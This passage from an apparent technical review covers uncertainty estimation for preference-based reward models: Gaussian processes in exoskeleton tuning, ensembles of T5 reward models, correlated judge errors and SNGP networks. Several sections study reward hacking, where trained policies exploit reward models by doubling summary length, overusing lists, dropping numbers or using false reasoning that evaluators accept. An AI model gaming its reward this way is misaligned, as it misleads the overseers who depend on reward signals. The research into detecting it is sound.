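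Liu and colleagues kept the wearer safe by restricting the torque settings to a range fixed in advance. They also drew 90% of the candidate settings from a distribution centred on settings that had scored well, which kept the search fairly local. They therefore did not need the Gaussian process's error bars to avoid dangerous settings.

| Study | Features | People | Data per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
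| Bıyık, mini-golf | 2 | 10 | 15 comparisons per learner | 74% of random pairs predicted |
| *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* | 1 | 3 | 20 trials | Matched blind rankings |
| Tucker and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 30 trials | Preferred to random gaits in 20 of 24 comparisons |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | 3 | 30 trials | Most labels within one category |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 20 comparisons | Preferred to random curves 90.7% of the time |

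Comparing a learned setting with a random one is an easy test. A harder test would compare it with the setting that people find for themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, 11 people adjusted four parameters of a hip exoskeleton without an algorithm. They settled on a preferred setting in 10.9 minutes on average, after trying about 30 settings. Sessions with Liu and colleagues' system averaged 20.6 minutes, including the test comparisons. The devices and the number of parameters differ, and neither study compares the two methods on the same device, so these times do not show which method is better. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) used only 12 comparisons per person because its pilot study had suggested that this number would avoid fatigue.

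There is less hardware evidence outside exoskeletons. The review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes a preference-based method that satisfied users sooner than random search did, but only in simulation. It also lists hardware experiments with subjective feedback, but these used numerical ratings and standard Bayesian optimisation.

### The cost of more features and more comparisons

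All of these studies used six features or fewer and at most a few dozen answers per person. One reason is the amount of computation required, which has two sources.

Choosing the next gait to try can take a lot of computation. Earlier methods divided each feature into m values and computed the posterior at every combination, which gives mᵈ points for d features. With ten values and six features there are a million gaits, and their covariance matrix would fill 8 terabytes. Tucker and colleagues found that their previous algorithm became inconveniently slow at four features and unusable at five. They now search along one random line at a time, drawn through the best gait found so far. The posterior is computed only for the points on that line and the gaits already judged, so regardless of the number of features, trial t involves at most m + 2(t − 1) gaits. With m = 10, that is at most 68 gaits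 at trial 30.

The amount of computation also depends on the number of comparisons. If N comparisons involve 2N different trajectories, the kernel matrix is 2N × 2N. Factorising an n × n matrix takes about n³/3 operations.

| | N = 100 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel matrix | 200 × 200 | 200,000 × 200,000 |
| Memory, at 8 bytes per entry | 0.32 megabytes | 320 gigabytes |
| Operations for one factorisation | 2.7 million | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
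| Time at 10¹² operations per second | 2.7 microseconds | 44 minutes |

Fitting a thousand times more comparisons takes a billion times more computation. Datasets for language models, such as the one of Reddit summaries, approach this scale. A large machine could fit a Gaussian process to such a dataset once, even though the Laplace approximation repeats the factorisation several times while searching for the peak of the posterior. Refitting after every answer, as active questioning requires, would be impractical.

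With numerical scores, a program could add a new score by extending the old factorisation, in about n² operations. Comparisons make the posterior non-Gaussian, so a new comparison moves the posterior's peak and changes the curvature matrix W, and the program has to redo much of the work. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) addresses this difficulty.

Using the fitted model also takes a lot of computation if the agent needs error bars. With n judged options, the mean for each new option takes about n multiplications and the variance about n². Reinforcement learning may need to score a million answers. With 200,000 judged options and the machine in the table, that would take 0.2 seconds for the means and 11 hours for the variances.

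Replacing the Gaussian process with another model can be much faster, but the uncertainty may no longer grow with distance from the data. *DT-PBO* (2025) fits a decision tree to comparisons and gives every option in the same leaf the same mean and variance. It ran 10 to 400 times faster than Gaussian processes on test functions with two to six inputs. The tree found better options on some rugged functions and worse ones on smooth functions. On people's rankings of sushi, the two models predicted preferences among unseen items about equally well (0.888 for the tree and 0.895 for the Gaussian process). But a leaf at the edge of the data has no outer boundary, so an option far outside the judged range gets the same variance as a familiar one in the same leaf.

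### Inducing points and the variance

The usual way to keep a Gaussian process while cutting its cost is to summarise it with a small set of inducing points. Let z be M points in feature space, with M much smaller than n, and let u be the rewards at those points. The approximation replaces the kernel between any two options with

q(x, y) = k(x, z) K_z⁻¹ k(z, y)

where K_z holds the kernel values among the inducing points. All information from the comparisons now passes through u. The cost falls from about n³/3 to about nM² operations. With n = 200,000 and M = 500, that is 5 × 10¹⁰ operations, roughly 50,000 times fewer. Random Fourier features, which some neural networks with a Gaussian-process layer use, cut the cost by approximating the kernel in a different way.

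The simplest version, the subset of regressors, uses q everywhere. An option's prior variance is then q(x, x), which falls to zero far from every inducing point. With a single inducing point and an RBF kernel, the standard deviation three lengthscales away is 0.01, whereas the full model gives 1. The approximation therefore assigns the smallest standard deviations to the least familiar options, which reverses the property that made the Gaussian process attractive.

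This changes what a cautious agent does. If the inducing points in the one-comparison example are at A and B, the rewards of A and B keep the correct means and standard deviations, so the lower confidence bound for A is still −0.52. C is unrelated to both points, so its reward becomes exactly 0 with no uncertainty. Its bound therefore rises from −1.00 to 0, and the agent now chooses C.

Better versions restore the missing variance by adding k(x, x) − q(x, x) to the variance of each new option. C's standard deviation returns to 1, and the agent chooses A again. However, these versions can overestimate uncertainty. If people have judged an option many times but no inducing point lies near it, its standard deviation stays close to the prior value, and the agent treats the option as unfamiliar. This is usually safer than underestimating uncertainty, but it wastes comparisons. Inducing points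 therefore need to cover the judged region, which takes many points when there are many features.

### A guarantee for kernel-based learning

The robotics experiments learned a score for a whole trajectory and mostly chose among a fixed set of candidates. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) proves a result for the harder problem in which the agent must also learn how its actions change the world. In each episode, the agent runs two policies from the same starting state. A person then says which trajectory was better, but the agent never sees the reward of an individual step.

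The PROSTO algorithm fits a reward function to the answers by logistic regression with a kernel. It then adds a random function drawn from a Gaussian process, with more variance in directions that past trajectories explored little. The algorithm makes a separate draw for each policy and treats the resulting reward as correct. These draws replace a fixed uncertainty bonus for the trajectory, which the agent could not compute in advance because the outcomes of its actions are still unknown.

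The guarantee concerns regret, the gap between the value of the best policy and the average value of the two policies the agent ran, summed over K episodes. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret grows no faster than

K^(1 − (β − 1)² / (2β(β + 1))), where β = 1 + 2ν/d

Here ν is the smoothness of a Matérn kernel and d is the total number of state and action dimensions. The exponent is always below 1, so the average regret per episode tends to zero. Pavlovic and colleagues describe this as the first such result for kernel-based preference feedback that a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve.

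The guaranteed rate is slow. With ν = 5/2, halving the bound on average regret takes about 660 times as many episodes when d = 4 and about 10²⁷ times as many when d = 20. The bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with episode length, because a logistic answer carries little information when one trajectory is far better than the other. This factor is about 22,000 for ten-step episodes with rewards between 0 and 1. These are worst-case bounds, and actual learning may be much faster.

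The proof assumes that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, that states and actions lie in a bounded region, and that the developer knows the right kernel. The reward and the transition probabilities must both belong to the kernel's function space, the set of functions that the kernel can represent with a finite measure of roughness. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with a Matérn kernel are almost surely too rough to belong to that kernel's own function space, so the theorem would not cover a true reward drawn from such a prior.

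The result also depends on a person comparing two new trajectories in every episode. These comparisons help correct bad extrapolations, as new evaluations do in Bayesian optimisation. The theorem does not bound the error of a reward model that an agent keeps optimising after the comparisons stop.

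## Distance awareness: definition, argument and the failure of ensembles

The Gaussian processes in the robotics studies grew less certain away from the data because their kernels correlate only nearby options. A neural network trained in the usual way has no such kernel. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) called the property a network would need to behave the same way "distance awareness" and argued that high-quality uncertainty estimates require it. According to *RewardUQ*, most reward models that report uncertainty instead use disagreement within an ensemble.

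### The definition

Let p(y | x) be a model's prediction for an input x, and let u(x) be some measure of uncertainty computed from that prediction, such as its variance. The model is distance-aware if there is a u for which

u(x) = v(d(x))

where v is a monotonic function and d(x) is the distance from x to the training data. In the longer version of the paper, published in 2022, Liu and colleagues define d(x) as the average distance from x to the training examples, under a metric that is "suitable" for the data, such as similarity in meaning for sentences. In a reward model, the training examples are the options people judged, and u can be the standard deviation of the reward.

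Their standard example of a distance-aware model is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. It meets the definition exactly when there is a single noise-free reward observation, because the variance at any other point then depends only on its distance from the observed point and rises towards the prior variance as that distance grows.

With more data, the Gaussian process no longer meets the definition as written. Suppose people have reported the rewards at x = 0 and x = 10 exactly, and the lengthscale is 1. Every point from 0 to 10 has an average distance of 5 from the two examples, so a distance-aware model would have to be equally uncertain at all of them. But the Gaussian process has a standard deviation of 0 at x = 0 and almost 1 at x = 5. The mismatch is worse under the 2020 version, which averages squared distances. That average is 25 at x = 5 and 50 at x = 0, so the unjudged midpoint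 counts as closer to the data than the judged points do.

The Gaussian process is more sensible here than the definition, because its variance depends mainly on the nearest judged options rather than on average distance. It also satisfies the looser statement that uncertainty rises with distance from the data. The difference matters for language because comparisons cover many separate topics. With an average distance, a bland text that is a little like everything could count as familiar even if nobody has judged anything close to it.

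### What an ordinary output layer measures

The last layer of an ordinary classifier multiplies the network's internal representation h(x) by a set of weights β. With two possible labels, the predicted probability of one of them is

1 / (1 + exp(−h(x)ᵀβ))

The decision boundary is the set of points where h(x)ᵀβ is zero and the probability is one half. The classifier's confidence depends on how far h(x) lies from this boundary, regardless of where the training data are. In the table, h(x) consists of two numbers, and h(x)ᵀβ is twice the first. Both numbers are between −1 and 1 for every training example.

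| Representation | Position | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Among the training data | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | Edge of the training data | 0.88 |
| (5, 0) | Far outside | 0.99995 |
| (1, 100) | Far outside | 0.88 |

The classifier becomes more confident as inputs move away from the data along the first direction, while its confidence stays the same along the second. Reward models usually have the same kind of output layer, with the boundary where two options score equally. A reward model therefore predicts with near certainty that an answer with five times the usual amount of some rewarded feature will win its comparisons.

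Liu and colleagues consider both distances reasonable measures of uncertainty. If new inputs come from the same source as the training data, distance to the boundary identifies the ambiguous ones, such as the two beach summaries. Liu and colleagues recommend distance to the training data when the inputs may shift and mistakes would have serious consequences. Chu and Ghahramani's formula for the probability that one option beats another uses both distances, since it divides the expected lead by a quantity that grows with the epistemic variance.

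### The minimax argument

The argument for distance awareness starts from the fact that the training domain, the set of inputs that training data come from, is only part of the input space. For example, a weather chatbot's training domain consists of weather questions, but users can type anything. Even with unlimited weather questions to train on, the correct response to other inputs could not be known with certainty.

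The argument scores predictions with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score only to the true probabilities. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Liu and colleagues reject calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, because a model can reduce it to zero by always predicting the overall frequency of each label, whatever the input.

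No model can minimise its expected score over all inputs, because the data do not constrain the truth outside the training domain. The paper therefore minimises the worst-case score instead. An imagined opponent, called nature, may choose any truth outside that domain, and the best prediction is the one whose worst score is lowest. The table shows the Brier scores for a comparison between A and B, where lower is better.

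| Predicted probability that A wins | Score if A wins | Score if B wins | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Any lean towards A lets nature make B the winner, so the best prediction is 0.5. With K possible labels it is 1/K for each. Liu and colleagues prove this for a broad family of scores that includes the Brier and logarithmic scores. Inside the domain the model should keep what it has learned, so the best prediction overall is

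P(x is inside) × learned prediction + P(x is outside) × uniform prediction

To follow this rule, a model has to estimate whether x lies inside the training domain. Liu and colleagues infer that it needs a good notion of the distance between x and the training data, so they call distance awareness a necessary condition for optimal uncertainty. This inference is informal. The proof shows only that a model must recognise inputs from outside the domain, which it might do without measuring distance, for instance with a classifier trained on inputs from inside and outside the domain.

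### An adversary, a border and a metric

The worst case that justifies a uniform prediction need not occur. In a footnote, Liu and colleagues concede that the uniform prediction is conservative. Their example is a classifier that has learned to recognise trucks and is shown a pickup truck, for which "truck" is a sensible guess. Similarly, if a reward model has learned to prefer accurate answers about history, the same preference is a sensible guess for questions about chemistry. A prediction of 0.9 has a better expected Brier score than 0.5 whenever it is right more than 70% of the time, so a model that generalises moderately well scores worse if it predicts 0.5 instead.

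The hostile assumption has some support in reward learning, because optimisation favours inputs that the reward model overrates. But the opponent in the proof chooses the truth rather than the inputs. The proof also treats the proportion of inputs outside the domain as fixed, whereas optimisation raises it.

The opponent in the minimax argument can also choose the truth separately at every input, so the prediction should be 50:50 just outside the domain as well as far from it. Uncertainty that rises gradually with distance makes sense only if nearby inputs have similar rewards, an assumption that is built into the Gaussian process's kernel but is not part of the minimax argument.

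A further problem is that the proof divides all inputs into two sets, inside and outside the training domain, with no overlap. This division is fairly clear for a classifier of handwritten digits, although Liu and colleagues note that other image collections may also contain numbers. Summaries have no such border because they can gradually become longer or more garbled. One can still apply the formula by treating membership in the domain as a matter of degree. If the learned prediction is 0.95 and an answer has an even chance of belonging to the domain, the combined prediction is 0.725. However, the proof gives no method for estimating that chance, which in a Gaussian process depends largely on the lengthscale.

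The definition also takes the metric as given, and a model can be distance-aware under one metric but not under another. A model that counts changed words satisfies the definition for word-edit distance, even though it treats the two tablet instructions from earlier as nearly identical. A metric suitable for rewards would place two texts far apart whenever people might value them very differently, but choosing such a metric requires much of the knowledge about rewards that the comparisons were meant to supply.

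### Indifference is not a low reward

A comparison has two outcomes, so the uniform prediction gives each option a 50% chance of winning. A chatbot can use such a prediction to decline to answer when no interpretation is clearly more likely than the others. But a policy in training has to produce some answer, and a 50:50 prediction does not favor a familiar answer over a strange one.

A reward model that outputs one score per option cannot represent this indifference consistently. In the one-comparison example, someone preferred A to B, and nobody has judged C. If C has an even chance against both A and B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three options the same reward, so the model cannot also score A above B.

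An uncertain reward can bring the predicted preference close to even. The Gaussian process in that example gives A a 0.58 chance of beating C. To lower this to 0.51 without changing the expected rewards, C's standard deviation would have to rise from 1 to about 16. With k = 1, C's lower confidence bound would then be −16 and its upper confidence bound +16. C would therefore be the least attractive option when ranked by the lower bound and the most attractive when ranked by the upper bound, with the same near-even prediction in both cases.

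The minimax argument for distance awareness penalises wrong predictions, not bad outcomes, so it does not by itself make an agent cautious. The worst-case planning of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does lead to caution, because the imagined opponent chooses the reward itself and the agent therefore avoids options whose reward could be too low.

### Ensembles of T5 reward models

If separately trained networks extrapolated in different directions, their disagreement would grow with distance from the data, and an ensemble would be distance-aware in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues ran the best-known test of this for reward models in 2023. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned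 each copy five times per task, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size.

They built ensembles of five from these. The members of a finetune ensemble share one pretrained copy, while each member of a pretrain ensemble comes from a different copy. This matters because models with the same pretraining tend to overrate the same answers. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choice an average score of 2.88. Models from the same pretrained copy gave that choice 2.63, and models from other copies gave it 2.35. Comparing a model with others from the same pretrained copy therefore detects less than half of the overrating found by comparing it with models from other copies.

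The table gives win rates for best-of-64 sampling with reward models of the largest size. A win means an even larger T5 reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting policy.

| Reward | Average of members | Average minus standard deviation | Lowest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | – | – |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |

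The pretrain ensemble lost about a third fewer of these contests than a single model did. The whole improvement came from averaging, since penalising disagreement slightly lowered the win rate. At the smallest size, however, the penalty raised the pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models it assessed and may have shared some of their errors. A different language model, PaLM 2, also favoured the ensembles, but it detected more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse.

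In reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, reducing the weight on the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average score from −0.46 to −1.78 for a single model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 for a pretrain ensemble that averaged its members. The ensemble reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. With the largest reward models, the same change raised both scores.

### The habits that survived

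Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies differed sharply from the judged examples. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the judged answers were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After training against the pretrain ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. The policy showed the same rise when trained against three of the five individual members, so the ensemble average followed the majority.

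The summaries showed similar drift. When policies were optimized against the ensemble, their Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied word for word from the post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries in the comparisons, but not nearly that long. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, the policies learned to write very short summaries and leave out numbers. Summaries that make fewer claims contain fewer errors, so every member of the ensemble rewarded them.

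Eisenstein and colleagues explain these results by citing earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where all the members agree because they extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers expect other methods that are not distance-aware to have the same weakness, including Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units to get varied predictions. They call for techniques that explicitly represent the shift away from the preference data, and cite Chu and Ghahramani's Gaussian process as an example.

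They did not test that remedy, and the list habit would be a hard case for it. Since 8% of the judged answers were already lists, a single list is not far from the data. The trained policy is unusual in how often it produces lists, which a measure of each answer's distance would not detect. Such a measure is more likely to detect summaries of twice the usual length.

### Why agreement can hide an error

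Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the algebra behind shared mistakes. Suppose each of J models scores an answer with an error c + uⱼ, where c is common to all the models and uⱼ belongs to model j alone. If these parts are independent and average zero,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

where disagreement means the variance of the scores across the models. The shared error c does not appear in the disagreement at all. The table gives both quantities as standard deviations for two ensembles of five.

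| Shared error | Individual error | Disagreement | Error of the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Penalizing disagreement would mean trusting the ensemble in the lower row less, although its average score is more than twice as accurate.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone, so collecting more scores from the same models does not help. If five models all give a rambling summary a score of 3, the summary may deserve a 3, or it may deserve a 0 and all five models overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires an outside check on quality, such as a human judgement, or an additional assumption.

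A kernel is one such assumption. Five Gaussian processes with the same kernel and the same comparisons would make identical predictions everywhere, yet each would still have a standard deviation near its prior value at points far from the data. This uncertainty does not depend on differences between trained copies, but it is only as good as the kernel's measure of similarity.

According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), an ensemble of n unbiased reward models with no shared errors yields a policy whose true reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n. Halving the remaining gap therefore takes about four times as many models. Members fine-tuned from the same base model may share errors, which averaging does not remove.

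### More varied ensembles

The T5 copies shared an architecture and a source of pretraining text, so a more varied ensemble might do better. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models keep value biases from their base models. They studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one rated variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. Members of an ensemble drawn from one family would therefore share a bias that a mixed ensemble would at least reveal through disagreement.

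Mixing suppliers is not always enough, however. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models acting as judges make the same mistakes. They convert the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

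Errors were much less correlated between frontier and open-weight judges, at 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of this mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the test pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

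These studies measured errors on fixed sets of examples and used prompted judges, not reward models fitted to comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a group of evaluators under optimisation by training a language model to solve school mathematics problems while several models judged its solutions. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but in both cases accuracy improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. With the group, this happened because the language model had found patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

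### Disagreement in larger networks

Larger networks may also disagree less simply because of their size. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network averages over many internal parts, much as an ensemble averages over its members, so separately trained wide networks make similar predictions. In his experiments on handwritten digits, disagreement shrank as the networks widened, while accuracy stayed stable. Disagreement still separated digits from pictures of clothing, and did so slightly better in wider networks. Because disagreement kept its ranking of inputs but shrank in size, a disagreement penalty tuned on small reward models could be too weak for large ones.

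*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) compares deep ensembles with a Gaussian process, though not for rewards. Graph neural networks make predictions about connected items, such as sensors along a road network. The ensemble members made similar predictions even on shifted data where their errors grew, and combining them improved the logarithmic score by less than 3%. On one dataset, a Gaussian process with much higher epistemic uncertainty scored better.

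### Where disagreement is informative

Ensembles do detect some bad answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models with quality scores from a stronger one. Among ordinary answers the correlation was −0.05, so disagreement gave almost no information about quality. Among unfamiliar answers, produced by a policy trained to make the two models disagree, it was −0.70. Part of that relationship comes from the policy's training, which favoured answers that one of the models scored low. Even so, a large disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that an answer is good.

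Averaging also brings a modest benefit when errors overlap. In a test by Afrin and Shihab on mathematics problems, five reward models together chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single models (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Neither penalising uncertainty nor taking the lowest score was reliably better than the plain average. The model that wrote the solutions solved only 3% of the problems, so the test provides little evidence about stronger systems.

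Liu and colleagues report the result most favourable to ensembles. They trained classifiers on requests to a digital assistant covering 150 services and tested whether the classifiers' uncertainty could identify requests that belonged to none of those services. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. An ordinary network scored 0.897. An ensemble of such networks scored 0.964, nearly matching the 0.969 of SNGP, the distance-aware network that the paper proposes. But people wrote those requests without trying to exploit the classifier, whereas a policy trained against an ensemble is rewarded for finding inputs that its members overrate together.

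## Networks that preserve distance: how SNGP works

A spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is a single network whose uncertainty estimate should grow as inputs get farther from its training data. Liu and colleagues replaced an ordinary network's output layer with an approximate Gaussian process and limited how much each hidden layer can distort distances. The Gaussian process takes the network's internal representation h(x) as its input, so the kernel compares learned features instead of pixels or words. This helps only if h(x) retains the differences that make an input unfamiliar.

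### Feature collapse

Suppose each input has two features and the correct label depends only on the first. A network can classify every training example correctly while discarding the second feature, so that h(x₁, x₂) = x₁. If the second feature stayed between −1 and 1 during training, the input (0.5, 100) is far from all the data. But the network maps both it and (0.5, 0) to 0.5, so a Gaussian process on top gives both inputs the same mean and small standard deviation. Mapping unfamiliar inputs to the representations of familiar ones is called feature collapse. Changing the kernel or lengthscale can't fix it, because the representation no longer contains the feature that distinguished the inputs.

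In a reward model, the discarded feature might be fluency. If people judged only fluent summaries, fluency predicts none of their choices, so a network that ignores it fits the comparisons just as well.

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the problem on "two moons", a toy dataset of two classes that form interlocking crescents. They trained networks with 12 residual layers on 500 points from each crescent and held back a separate cluster as unfamiliar data. Networks with an ordinary output layer were uncertain only in a narrow band between the crescents, and an ensemble of ten did no better at the unfamiliar cluster. A network with only the Gaussian-process output layer added also remained confident far from the data, especially near that cluster. Limiting the hidden layers while keeping the ordinary output layer improved the representation, but the output layer still grew confident away from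 the data. Only the network with both changes resembled a Gaussian process fitted directly to the two coordinates.

Their explanation is that training pushes the representations of the two classes as far from the decision boundary as possible. This stretches the directions that separate the classes and leaves the network insensitive to changes in other directions.

Training the network and the Gaussian process together can make the collapse worse. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied deep kernel learning, which adjusts the network and the kernel settings together to raise an approximation to the marginal likelihood, in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. Late in training, the term that measures fit approaches a constant, so further gains have to come from the complexity term, −½ log|K + σ²I|, which the network can raise by mapping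 training examples closer together. For two examples with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, increasing their correlation from 0 to 0.99 lowers the determinant from 1.02 to 0.04 and raises the term from −0.01 to 1.61. In one demonstration, an unconstrained network mapped a plane of points almost onto a line, and a point from an area with no training data was mapped onto the training data.

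The researchers then trained two deep-kernel methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and measured how well each method's uncertainty separated these photographs from SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The methods scored 0.498 and 0.876 without constraints, and 0.959 and 0.958 with them. However, the constrained versions also used a different architecture, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the constraint.

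### Limiting each hidden layer

The property that SNGP aims for is distance preservation, also called the bi-Lipschitz condition:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′)

Here d is the distance between two inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps the representations of different inputs apart, which rules out feature collapse. The upper bound prevents a trivial change to the input from moving the representation far.

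Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it:

h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)

If the correction changes more slowly than the input, it cannot cancel the differences between inputs. For example, if g(x) = −0.9x, the block outputs 0.1x, so distances shrink to a tenth of their original size but do not vanish.

To limit the correction, SNGP limits its weights. For g(x) = a(Wx + b), where a is a standard activation function that never stretches distances, the greatest possible stretch is at most the spectral norm of W. This is the matrix's largest singular value, or the largest factor by which multiplying by W can lengthen a vector. After every training step, spectral normalisation compares an estimate λ̂ of the spectral norm with a chosen bound c:

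W ← cW / λ̂ if λ̂ > c; otherwise W stays the same

Computing the spectral norm exactly at every step would be slow, so SNGP uses power iteration. Starting from a random vector u, each round computes

v = Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, then u = Wv / ‖Wv‖, then λ̂ = uᵀWv

Repeated multiplication turns the vectors towards the direction that W stretches most. If W doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, its spectral norm is 2. Starting from a vector with equal coordinates, the first round estimates the norm as 1.94 and the second as 2.00. With c = 0.95, the rescaled matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 0.95 and the second by 0.24, so rescaling also weakens a direction already within the bound. Liu and colleagues found one round per training step sufficient. The weights change little between steps, so each estimate can start from the previous one.

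A small c preserves distances better but makes each block closer to passing its input through unchanged, so the network is less expressive. Liu and colleagues recommend trying 0.9, 0.95, 1, 2 and so on, and keeping the smallest value that does not reduce accuracy.

### The Gaussian-process layer

SNGP avoids the large kernel matrix of an exact Gaussian process by turning the representation into a fixed number D of random Fourier features:

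φ(x) = √(2σ²/D) · cos(W_L h(x) + b_L)

Each entry of the matrix W_L is a random draw from a standard Gaussian, and each entry of b_L is a random angle between 0 and 2π. Training never changes either of them. The product of two inputs' features then approximates the RBF kernel with variance σ²:

φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) ≈ σ² exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / 2)

This works because 2 cos A cos B = cos(A − B) + cos(A + B). The random angles make the second term average to zero, and averaging the first over the Gaussian draws gives exactly the RBF kernel. Liu and colleagues use 1,024 features, which leaves an error of about 1/√1,024, or 0.03, in the correlation between two distant inputs.

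The network's score is a weighted sum of these features:

g(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ

Each output weight in β has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ. Gradient descent trains β and the hidden layers together by minimising

−log p(labels | g) + ‖β‖² / 2τ

Apart from spectral normalisation, this is how developers train an ordinary network. In the last pass through the training data, the program also adds up a precision matrix. For a task with two labels, the matrix is

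Σ⁻¹ = I/τ + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

where pᵢ is the predicted probability for training example i. (The paper's own formulas use τ sometimes for the prior variance and sometimes for its inverse.) Inverting the matrix once gives the covariance of β. This is the Laplace approximation again, applied to 1,024 output weights instead of to the reward of every option.

For a new input, the mean and variance of the score are

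m(x) = φ(x)ᵀβ̂

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

where β̂ holds the trained weights. The predicted probability allows for the variance by shrinking the score:

p(x) ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

A score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 if the variance is 0, 0.93 if it is 1 and 0.71 if it is 25. When a new input is far from the training data in the representation space, its features are almost uncorrelated with those of the training examples, so its score also returns towards 0.

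SNGP takes much less computation than an exact Gaussian process. Its precision matrix has about a million entries however many examples there are, whereas an exact Gaussian process on 100,000 comparisons needed a matrix with 40 billion entries. On the machine from the earlier estimate, computing variances for a million answers would take about one second instead of 11 hours, not counting the time to run the network on each answer.

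As in the Gaussian process fitted to comparisons, clear-cut examples reduce the variance least. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for an ambiguous example but only 0.0099 for one with a predicted probability of 0.99. Suppose the training set contains 100 copies of one input and the prior variance of its score is 1. The score's standard deviation falls to 0.20 if p = 0.5, but only to 0.71 if p = 0.99. A network trained until nearly all its predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1 can therefore have substantial score variance even in the middle of its training data.

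Using a fixed number of features can also make SNGP overconfident away from the data when there are many examples. The output layer is a linear model with 1,024 unknown weights, and enough data will determine all of them, whatever region the data come from. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained SNGP on one-dimensional data in two clusters with a gap between them. With 1,000 examples, the error bar in the gap was wide, but with a million it was indistinguishable from the error bar inside the clusters. An exact Gaussian process with an RBF kernel would have stayed uncertain in the gap.

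The lengthscale matters less than in an ordinary Gaussian process. Liu and colleagues usually set it to 2 and found that results were not very sensitive to it, which they attribute to the hidden layers adjusting to the kernel during training. They estimate σ on held-out data, because networks fit their training data too closely for the right amount of uncertainty to be estimated from it.

### The guarantee in numbers

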